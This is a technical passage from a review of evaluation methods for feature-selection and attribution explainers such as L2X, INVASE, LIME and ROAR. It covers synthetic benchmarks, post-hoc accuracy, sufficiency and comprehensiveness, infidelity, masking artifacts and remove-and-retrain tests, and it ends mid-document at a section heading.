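On Syn1, LIME scores close to chance, with a true positive rate of 19% (chance is 18%) and a false discovery rate of 81% (chance is 82%). The cause is probably the method itself. If LIME fits its linear model over a broad neighbourhood of the instance, the positive and negative effects of x1 in the product x1x2 cancel out. The INVASE paper reports similarly poor scores for LIME on this dataset, 13.8% and 86.2%.

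LASSO's 0% on Syn1 is no worse than chance. LASSO selects one set of features for the whole dataset, and two features picked at random from eleven miss both relevant ones 65% of the time. The median of 20 random runs would therefore usually be 0%, even though the mean is about 18%.

For a method meant to adapt to each instance, a stricter baseline than chance is the best single list of features, applied to every instance. For Syn4 with k = 5, that list is x1, x2, x11 and any two of x3 to x6. It includes all three relevant features when x11 is negative and three of the five otherwise, for a TPR of 80% and an FDR of 40%. The random forest's 67% and 40% are the scores of a different fixed list, x3 to x6 plus x11. SHAP's TPR of 72% and FDR of 38% on Syn4 are far better than chance but give little sign that its selections adapt to the instance.

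### Why L2X's scores differ so much between studies

L2X has done much better on Syn4 elsewhere:

- Yoon and colleagues originally reported a TPR of 79.5% and an FDR of 21.8%, as reprinted by Peng and colleagues.
- Jethani and colleagues got 78.5% and 22.0% in 2021, and TPRs of about 81% on Syn5 and Syn6.
- Oosterhuis and colleagues got 79.2% and 34.7% in 2024.

The gap between these results and 44% is too large to be noise. Conflicting versions of the additive rule can't explain it either, because Syn4 doesn't use that rule.

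The choice of k explains only some of the differences. Jethani and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 7 and chose 4 for Syn4, a value that also fits the original scores. Those scores could not have come from k = 5, because an FDR of 21.8% would then be almost the lowest possible and would require a TPR of at least 97%. The 2024 scores fit k = 5, the value Ellinson and colleagues used, and the TPR is still 79%. When Ellinson and colleagues set k to 4, L2X remained at chance.

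The activation function, which determines how each unit in a network responds to its input, is not a convincing cause. According to Ellinson and colleagues, L2X uses the ReLU function for Syn1 and Syn2 and SELU for Syn4 to Syn6. Its TPR was below the original on all six datasets, so the problem isn't specific to either function. The code is also an unlikely cause, since the 2021 and 2026 studies both cite L2X's public repository.

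The best evidence comes from a further experiment in which Ellinson and colleagues trained each method once on 1,000,000 instances. L2X's TPR on Syn4 rose from 44% to 83%, and its FDR fell from 65% to 32%. On Syn1, its TPR rose from 30% to 100%, and its FDR fell from 70% to 0%. LIME barely improved on Syn1, with a TPR of only 24% and an FDR of 76%, which supports the view that its failure has a different cause.

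L2X was most likely undertrained in the main comparison, and may not need more than 10,000 instances. Jethani and colleagues did well with 10,000, training for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Ellinson and colleagues list the number of epochs for Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X but not for L2X, whose whole run, including the explanations, took three seconds. If the number of epochs stayed the same, 100 times as much data also meant 100 times as many updates to the networks. Training L2X on the same 10,000 instances until its loss on held-out data stops falling would test this explanation.

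Tuning can matter this much for other methods too. Hide&Seek gradually increases its penalty on the size of the selection during training. Its average F1 over the six datasets was 97% with the original schedule, but 44% with one that raised the penalty too early.

So the 2026 table is poor evidence about what L2X can do, although Hide&Seek still did better in the million-instance run, scoring 100% and 1% on Syn4. Of the higher L2X scores, the 2024 result is barely better than the best single list. The original result is more convincing, because the best list of four features would score only 70% and 37.5%.

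### Correlated features and the credit data

When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with correlated features, Hide&Seek had the highest average F1 throughout. Peng and colleagues tested INVASE on 100 features with correlated neighbours. On Syn1, its TPR fell from 100% to 69% and its FDR rose from 0% to 28%. On Syn3, its TPR stayed above 90%, but its FDR rose from 0% to 72%. Peng and colleagues' own method, which models the dependence between selections, kept perfect scores on both datasets.

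INVASE did better on some of the credit card data with invented labels. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 | 67 | 100 | 74 | 81 | 71 |
| INVASE | 100 | 100 | 99 | 57 | 74 | 62 |
| REAL-X | 86 | 59 | 69 | 62 | 66 | 52 |

INVASE's lead over Hide&Seek on Syn1 was negligible, but on Syn2 INVASE found exactly the right features, while Hide&Seek had a TPR of 67% and an FDR of 26%. INVASE also had a lower FDR on Syn4 (31% against 34%) and Syn6 (31% against 39%), but Hide&Seek had a higher F1 on both because its TPR was higher.

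The Syn2 result probably reflects redundancy between consecutive monthly bills. If the columns are in the order listed in the paper, all four relevant features are bills from consecutive months. Hide&Seek predicted the Syn2 labels better than INVASE did, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.863, so better predictions don't guarantee better selections.

INVASE also scored higher in some comparisons with 100 independent features. On Syn6 its F1 was 84%, against 70% for Hide&Seek and 75% for an ensemble of ten Hide&Seek models. On the California housing data, Hide&Seek led with 88%, and INVASE and REAL-X tied at 83%. L2X had a TPR of 52% there, not far above the 43% expected from picking three features at random, since three of the seven are relevant in each record.

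Repeated runs are needed to interpret differences of a few points. INVASE's switch-feature selection rate, averaged over Syn4 to Syn6, was 55%, 6% and 72% in single runs at correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Correlation is unlikely to have caused such jumps. Repeated runs can be slow, however. One INVASE run took 79 minutes, so 20 runs on a single dataset take more than a day, while 20 runs of Hide&Seek take under two minutes.

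### Ranks, fixed sizes and variable sizes

A fixed k puts a limit on the score. In Syn4 with k = 5, a perfect ranking still yields two irrelevant features whenever only three are relevant. The FDR is 40% in those instances and 0% in the rest, an average of 20%. A smaller k lowers the FDR but also the TPR:

| k | Best TPR | Best FDR | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 12.5% | 87.3% |
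| 5 | 100% | 20% | 87.5% |

A method that selects the same number of features, k, for every instance cannot achieve an F1 above 87.5% on this dataset. Hide&Seek exceeds that limit, with a TPR of 99% and an FDR of 4%, partly because it can select three features in one instance and five in the next. SHAP has an FDR of 38%, compared with 64% for random picks and 20% for a perfect ranking, which puts it almost 60% of the way from random to perfect.

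Ranks avoid this problem and suit methods that score every feature, especially when nobody has decided how many features to show. Because the median rank can hide a complete miss, the evaluator should also report the position of the lowest-ranked relevant feature. In the example at the start of this section, that position is 6, so a user would have to look at the top six features to see all three relevant ones. Ranks don't measure whether a method can select the right number of features.

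Fixed-size subsets are better when every explanation has to require the same effort from the reader, as with L2X's ten-word selections from film reviews. The evaluator should choose the subset size, k, before seeing the scores and report the chance and best possible values next to the results. Setting k separately for each instance, to match the number of relevant features, would remove the limit that a fixed k places on the best possible score, but would give the method information it wouldn't have in real use.

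Methods that choose how many features to select are preferable when the number of relevant features varies and the user wants to know that number. They still need a setting, usually a penalty λ on the number of selected features, which can be hard to choose. In the test with 100 features, Ellinson and colleagues first set INVASE's λ to 1.2, the logical choice based on its predictive performance. Its F1 on Syn1 was 0%. With λ = 0.6 it was 100%, but they could identify that value only because they knew the relevant features. A fair test tunes λ without using that knowledge, as a user with real data would have to, and then reports F1 over a range of λ values to show how much it depends on the choice.

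## Scoring on real data by showing the model only the selected features

Film reviews come with no record of which words determine their labels, so an evaluator can't calculate a true positive rate for L2X's ten words. The evaluator can instead use post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues introduced and used in all three of their tests on real data.

### Post-hoc accuracy

For the film reviews, the calculation has five steps:

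1. Run the classifier on the full review and record the label it predicts.
2. Run the selector on the same review to get ten words.
3. Replace every other word with zeros.
4. Run the same classifier, without retraining it, on the masked review.
5. Record a match if the two predicted labels are the same.

Post-hoc accuracy is the share of matches in the test set. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, give a formula that amounts to

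(1/n) Σ 1[arg max p(y | x) = arg max p(y | x_S)],

where n is the number of inputs, x_S is the masked input, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Some mismatches may be due to the masking itself, since the classifier never saw such inputs in training.

The masked review has to go to the original classifier, not to the predictor that L2X trains alongside its selector. Training adapts the predictor to masked inputs, so it can recover labels that the classifier would get wrong. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) tested both networks on images of handwritten 3s and 8s. Given the pixels L2X selected, the predictor matched the classifier's original label 98.5% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the classifier. A predictor can also learn to infer the label from which pixels were selected, which is a form of encoding.

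### L2X's results

| Data | Model | Features shown | Post-hoc accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Convolutional network | 10 words | 90.8% |
| IMDB reviews | Hierarchical LSTM | 1 sentence | 84.9% |
| MNIST digits 3 and 8 | Convolutional network | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% |

The convolutional network looks for patterns in runs of three words. The hierarchical LSTM reads the words of each sentence in order and then combines the sentences. Chen and colleagues divided each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. In each test, the model saw less than a tenth of a typical input. Ten words are about 4% of an average review, and four patches are 8% of an image.

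One of these figures appears as "0.90.8" in the paper's digital text, but the prose has "over 90%", so 90.8% is almost certainly right. The LSTM figure is 84.9% in the table but 84.4% in the prose. The paper also reports 84.4% for its human test with ten words, so the prose may repeat that number by mistake.

These results may be weaker than they look, because Chen and colleagues give nothing to compare them with. They didn't score randomly chosen words or patches, and they ran LIME, SHAP and the other methods only on synthetic data. If ten random words preserved the label in 85% of reviews, L2X's 90.8% would be unimpressive.

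### Baselines and competing methods

Panda and colleagues repeated the test on 3s and 8s with four patches. L2X scored 94.2%, close to the original result. Saliency maps scored 86.8%, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions of an image, scored 80.4%. Panda and colleagues' own method scored 95.3%.

They also compared each method with random selection, using the label's probability instead of accuracy. For each image, they took the label's probability given the selected patches and subtracted its probability given the same number of random patches. The average difference was 0.318 for L2X and 0.351 for their own method. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the label's average probability given random patches must have been at most 0.65, so random patches would probably have had much lower accuracy than L2X. But random patches are an easy baseline to beat on MNIST, because the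 outer ring of the image contains 24 of the 49 patches and is usually blank. Choosing at random among patches that contain some ink would be a fairer test.

L2X did much worse on small color photographs of birds and trucks. With 20% of the pixels, its post-hoc accuracy was 51%, and its selections gave the label a slightly lower probability than random ones did.

For text, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, compared five methods with ten words each. AIM is their own method. VIBI trains a selector for a fixed number of features, as L2X does, and FI computes importance scores from gradients. The table shows post-hoc accuracy in percent:

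| Method | IMDB (2 classes) | HateXplain (2 classes) | AG News (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 99.6 | 93.0 | 97.9 |
| L2X | 84.8 | 75.3 | 90.1 |
| LIME | 79.0 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| FI | 71.7 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| VIBI | 56.8 | 67.3 | 66.6 |

L2X beat LIME on film reviews and news articles but lost to it on HateXplain, a set of social media posts that may contain hate speech. L2X's 84.8% on IMDB isn't directly comparable with the 90.8% originally reported, because Vo and colleagues explained a different type of network.

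AIM's near-perfect score is partly a result of its training, in which it runs the classifier on masked inputs and learns from the responses. Post-hoc accuracy measures the same kind of responses. L2X learns only from the classifier's outputs on full reviews. Vo and colleagues also tuned every method for the highest post-hoc accuracy, and they didn't include random words.

In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues tested five methods on the 3s and 8s, but published only pictures of the selected patches. They favor the methods that consistently marked the left arcs, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. This is a judgement of plausibility, since a classifier could tell the digits apart in some other way.

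### Agreement with the model or with the true label

Post-hoc accuracy compares the classifier's prediction from the selected features with its prediction from the full input, so it doesn't use the true label. Suppose the classifier, which had marked the Bollywood review positive, predicted "negative" when shown only *parasite* and *mistake*. The new prediction would match the true label, but post-hoc accuracy would rightly count it as a failure to explain the model.

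Agreement with the model's original label can differ a lot from agreement with the true label. The convolutional network was right on 90% of the reviews, and masking changed its label on 9.2%. The masked predictions would match the true label on 80.8% of reviews if every change turned a correct label into a wrong one, and on 99.2% if every change corrected an error. An evaluator who reports only "accuracy with ten words" should therefore say whether the predictions were compared with the model's original labels or the true ones.

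### Why agreement is cheap with two classes

Even if a masked review contained no useful information, the classifier would still match its original label about half the time, provided it predicts both labels equally often. VIBI's 56.8% on IMDB is barely above this floor. AG News has four topics, so the floor there is about 25%, and VIBI's 66.6% is much further above it. One way to adjust for the different floors is to compute (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor), which gives VIBI 14% on IMDB and 55% on AG News. L2X's original 90.8% becomes 82%.

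The floor, which is the score of an explanation that selects nothing, is higher when one label dominates. If a classifier labels 70% of posts as hateful and also labels a completely masked post as hateful, the floor is 70%. An evaluator can find it by running the classifier once on a blank input and calculating the share of its original labels that match the blank input's label.

In another experiment, Vo and colleagues used AIM to select words for each label in turn, regardless of which label the classifier had given the full review. Shown only the selected words, the classifier predicted the intended label in 98.1% of the IMDB test reviews for one label and 99.0% for the other. At least 97% of the reviews must therefore contain some words that make the classifier predict "positive" and others that make it predict "negative". The two sets of words overlapped by less than 1%. So a selector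 that knows the classifier's label can nearly always find words that reproduce it, and a match is weak evidence that those words decided the prediction on the full review.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Post-hoc accuracy also ignores confidence. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as a match, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a failure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, use the probabilities themselves. Let f(x) be the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input. Then

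sufficiency = f(x) − f(selected words only)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(all words except the selected ones).

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on a full review, 0.90 on the ten selected words, and 0.60 on the review without those words. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because the selected words preserve more of the model's confidence, while a higher comprehensiveness score is better. Here the ten words almost reproduce the prediction, and deleting them weakens it considerably but does not change the label.

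The sufficiency score can be negative. If the ten words alone gave a probability of 0.99, the score would be −0.04, which ranks as better than a perfect match. L2X's theoretical objective would penalize the same selection for exceeding the model's confidence on the full text.

The scores mean little without a baseline. These are the ERASER results for a single model on film reviews:

| Word ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
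|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods clearly beat random rankings here. But on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, random rankings had a sufficiency of 0.122, almost as good as the gradient method's score on film reviews. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, random rankings scored 0.487, which is better than attention's 0.583 because lower scores are better. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise finds that sufficiency is hard to interpret in absolute terms, and concludes that it reflects the influence of the words outside the selection.

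Vo and colleagues measure changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which show differences between very confident predictions more clearly than changes in probability do. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds. On IMDB, deleting the ten selected words lowered the log-odds by 7.53 for AIM, 2.92 for L2X and 0.09 for VIBI.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, instead define sufficiency as the share of cases in which the selected words preserve the label, averaged over selections of different sizes. This is post-hoc accuracy under another name. Higher is better, the reverse of ERASER's sufficiency score. They also use the same number of words for every method and for the random baseline, so that no method gains by showing the model more text.

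### Redundant evidence

A selection can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness when the input contains more evidence than the model needs. *What made you do this?* (2018) describes one such function, which takes the maximum over several separate groups of features. Suppose a review has two groups of damning words, A and B, with five words each. A complete group gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, and a group with any word missing gives 0.40. The model outputs the higher of the two groups' probabilities.

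| Selection | Selected words only | Selected words deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| One word from A and one from B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All of A and all of B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 |

Selecting A is enough to reproduce the prediction, but deleting it changes nothing because B remains. If the selection is one word from each group, deleting those two words changes the prediction because both groups are now incomplete, but the two words alone can't reproduce it. Only the ten-word selection does well on both measures, although five words are enough to produce the label. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set will therefore get a poor comprehensiveness score even when it finds that set.

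Real data show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, a classifier of 3s and 8s kept its original label for 91.4% of images when it saw only the pixels L2X selected, and for 91.2% when it saw only the others. Gradient-based selections did better on both measures, with 98.2% for the selected pixels and 68.8% for the others, where lower is better. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) deleted the word that LIME ranked highest in each film review. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to about 85%, so in most reviews the remaining words were enough for a correct prediction.

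### Curves over the number of features

The scores so far depend on the size of the selection, k. DeYoung and colleagues give two ways to handle this for methods that rank words. The first sets k to the average length of the passages that people marked as evidence in that dataset. The second tests the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. Suppose that deleting these shares of a review lowers the probability by 0.12, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.71. The formula also counts the case where nothing is deleted, which adds a drop of 0, so the average is 2.28 / 6 = 0.38.

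Researchers still use this approach, with variations. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies it to large language models with steps from 10% to 50%. Leaving out the smallest deletions will usually raise comprehensiveness, so its scores aren't directly comparable with ERASER's. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) uses both measures on tables of medical data.

For images, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed or restored. The deletion test sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with the most important, and records the probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area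 is good.

The tests remove information in different ways for practical reasons. If pixels are restored onto a plain background, the shape of the restored region can mislead the classifier, which might mistake an oval for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it works badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with one network, while LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. Petsiuk and colleagues give no random baseline, but *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives one for insertion. In one of its comparisons, a random order scored 0.233 and RISE scored 0.546, but hiding one region at a time, an established way to rank pixels, scored only 0.154. The same paper warns that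 the first few steps largely determine both scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that insertion rewards maps that spread importance widely, and prefers deletion because deletion starts with images close to the original.

L2X is awkward to test with curves because its selector is trained for one value of k. Vo and colleagues found that a selector trained to pick five words may pick some that a selector trained to pick ten leaves out. An evaluator can rank words by the weights from a single selector or retrain the selector for every point on the curve. The two approaches may give different results, so the evaluator should report which one they used.

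### Infidelity for importance scores

Some methods claim more than a ranking. If LIME gives one word a score of 0.3 and another 0.2, it implies something about how much the output would change without each word. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test such claims by comparing predicted changes with actual ones:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

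Here φ is the list of importance scores, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over those changes. Lower values of the metric are better.

Suppose a review contains *boring* and *long*, with each word coded as 1 if present and 0 if deleted. The probability of "negative" is 0.9 with both words, 0.6 without *boring*, 0.7 without *long*, and 0.2 without either. An explanation scores *boring* 0.3 and *long* 0.2.

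| Deleted | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *boring* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| *long* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

If the three deletions are equally likely, the original scores have an infidelity of 0.04 / 3, or 0.013. The Shapley values, 0.4 and 0.3, do better, at 0.007. But the ranking reverses if the evaluator deletes only one word at a time. The original scores then have an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values 0.01.

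Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the changes are tiny and affect single features, the best possible explanation is the gradient. Removing one feature at a time favors scores that measure the effect of each removal, and removing sets of features drawn from a particular distribution favors Shapley values. An evaluator should therefore choose changes that match what the explanation is supposed to predict before comparing methods. Even then, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

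Infidelity doesn't suit a selection without scores, because it makes no numerical prediction. Treating the mask as a list of scores would imply that deleting any selected word lowers the probability by 1. L2X's weights don't help, because they determine which words the selector is likely to pick, not how much the classifier's output should change when those words are deleted.

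## Dealing with masked inputs the model was never trained on

When L2X keeps ten words of a film review, the classifier receives those words scattered among 390 positions filled with zeros. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because no review in the training data looked like that. Most of the three-word runs that the network processes now contain one word or none. If its prediction changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the unfamiliar form of the input.

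Masking can reduce a model's accuracy more by making the input unfamiliar than by removing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color. A network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5%, but one trained on the masked photographs reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the loss of the others accounts for at most 13 points of the 76-point drop. Unfamiliar inputs also affect text models. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every word of the input to RoBERTa, a language model that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. It did worse than always predicting the most common class.

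Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise a different concern. They argue that replacing features is clearly what changes a single trained model's output, but that the model's response to a kind of input it never saw in training depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose two networks learn the sentiment of single words, and both give *boring* a 0.95 probability of being negative. The evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. The first network happens to give the token a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the second gives it 0.10. The importance of *boring* is then 0.05 in the first network and 0.85 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

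### How the replacement value changes the winner

Suppose a model computes a patient's risk as 0.01 × age + 0.2 × smoker, where smoker is 1 or 0. For a 50-year-old smoker, one explanation selects age and another selects smoking. Setting age to zero lowers the risk by 0.50 and setting smoker to zero lowers it by 0.20, so the explanation that selects age scores higher. If the mean age is 48 and 20% of patients smoke, replacing age with its mean lowers the risk by only 0.02 and replacing smoker with its mean lowers it by 0.16, so the explanation that selects smoking scores higher. Setting age to zero also gives the model a smoker aged 0, a kind of patient it was never trained on.

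Replacing masked values with random draws from other patients' records keeps each value realistic but not the combination of values. If two normally distributed columns have a correlation of 0.9, replacing one of them with random draws leaves 34% of rows with a gap between the two values as large as the gap in the most extreme 0.3% of real rows.

For text, Hase and colleagues compared five replacements by removing random words and measuring the model's accuracy:

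- a mask token;
- an attention mask, which stops the network from using a word's position at all;
- deletion, which closes the gap and shortens the text;
- zeros in place of the word's embedding;
- words proposed by a language model, with the prediction averaged over the proposals.

The mask token and the attention mask disturbed the models least. With BERT, another language model, on short film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zeros than with the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same data, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. The language model's proposals were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement.

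These differences are larger than many of the gaps between explainers. To see whether unfamiliar inputs affect the ranking of explainers, Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with models that had also trained on randomly masked text. They used the attention mask in both cases. The table gives sufficiency in percentage points on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Lower is better. Anchors looks for words that preserve the prediction in nearly all altered versions of the text, and gradient search adjusts a selection step by step to improve the score.

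| Method | Ordinary models | Models also trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 34.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Best of many random selections | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary models but lost to it on the others. The last row helps explain why. On an ordinary model, trying random selections was enough to find one that made the model more confident in the label than the full text did. Such selections are easier to find when the model responds erratically to masked text, so a method that searches for high scores can exploit those erratic responses.

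In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) also found that changing only the values used to replace removed pixels changed which method ranked first. They compared four versions of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They removed the most important pixels first and retrained the network each time. With mean values, the plain version ranked first and a version that averages over noisy copies of the image ranked last. With values estimated from neighboring pixels, the averaging version ranked first.

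### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the original model to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the mean color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels removed, training five networks each time.

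A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of pixels removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter, which ignores the model | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.4% |

Three established methods did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, did far better. Hooker and colleagues describe the three established methods as worse than random at every level of removal, but their full results contain small exceptions. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 58.5% after removing the 10% of pixels that Guided Backprop ranked highest, slightly lower than the 60.1% after removing random pixels.

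This approach takes a lot of computation. The study tested 18 rankings on three datasets, both by removing the top pixels and by keeping them instead, which required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. The evaluator also has to explain every training input, which is slow for methods such as LIME that query the model many times per input.

Redundant features are another difficulty, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is removed. Madsen and colleagues describe a recursive version for text that recalculates the ranking after each round of removal, so a word can move up once its duplicate is removed.

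### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures a different model from the one that produced the explanations, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. A correct explanation can still fail the test. In the earlier example of a table with the same measurement in two columns, a correct explanation names the column that the model uses. When that column is removed, a new model learns to use the other one and loses no accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than as a measure of one particular model.

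Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data illustrates this. They generated sixteen features, four of which carried information about the label, and added noise from a shared source to all sixteen. They then removed the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model quickly lost accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to go. They counted this as a success for ROAR because the ranking was the worst possible one. It was the worst possible ranking for describing the data, but not for describing the original model. A least-squares model gives weight to the twelve uninformative features because they help cancel the shared noise, so the original model did depend on them, and the test without retraining correctly showed this.

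### Better scores from less informative maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026; first posted in 2023) raises a further objection based on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If someone blurs a map of importance scores without using the model again, the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did. So if blurring improves the ROAR score, a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative.

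One counterexample to ROAR has two coin flips, x1 and x2, and a label equal to x1. One explainer's map always names x1 and another's always names x2, so the map identifies the explainer. ROAR removes the named feature and retrains the model. Accuracy is 50%, or chance, without x1 and 100% without x2, for an average of 75%. If both maps are then processed so that they always name x1, the average falls to 50%. This is the best possible ROAR result, although the maps no longer contain any information about the model or the explainer. But the new maps are correct about the data, so the example counts against ROAR only if the explanation is supposed to describe the model.

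Song and colleagues then blurred real maps in two ways, on three image datasets. Each way gave 81 comparisons with the original maps. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and max-pooling, which spreads each high score to nearby pixels, improved it in 74. Their most striking result needs no explainer at all. On a set of bird photographs, they removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area:

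| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct much of a photograph from scattered pixels, but it cannot fill in a large hole. Removing random pixels is therefore too weak a baseline for a method that marks compact regions. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects, so part of their large lead in the ImageNet results may come from the shape of their masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps made its ROAR result match those of two smoother methods.

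Given the theorem, an evaluator should compare every map with a blurred copy of itself and with random regions of similar shape. The theorem doesn't show that blurred maps are worse explanations. A noisy map may contain a lot of information about the model and still rank the wrong pixels highest, and blurring can correct the ranking.

### Keeping the top features instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) corrects a different fault in ROAR. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted label. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these features stay in the input, where they can be very informative. Suppose the same vertical stroke appears in images of 1s and in some images of 7s. ROAR removes it from the 1s, where it is strong evidence for the label, but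 leaves it in the 7s, where it counts against the label. The stroke then appears only in 7s, so a retrained network can identify any image with the stroke as a 7 with certainty.

ROAR's original results support this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes their signs, the three basic methods became slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the features with the highest scores and removing the rest. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, and the version that needs the least computation adjusts only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, that version takes about a hundredth as much computation as full retraining. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits with 90% of pixels removed.

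| Ranking | Remove top pixels, retrain (lower is better) | Keep top pixels, retrain (higher is better) | Keep top pixels, adjust last layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |

Integrated Gradients moves from last place to first. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence for their test because theory leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. This is weak support, since an evaluation is meant to check such expectations. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) suggests that some of the poor scores ROAR gave were accurate. Its experiments used images with a digit in one half and a meaningless square in the other. The gradients of networks trained in the standard way highlighted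 both halves, although only the digit determined the label.

The repair also doesn't answer the objection from Song and colleagues. They worked mainly with squared scores, which have no signs, and blurring still improved the results. Keeping the top pixels creates a new risk, because a network trained on them may learn the label from their positions. Any resulting gain in accuracy counts in the explainer's favor here, whereas in ROAR it counts against the explainer.

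### ROAD: better replacements without retraining

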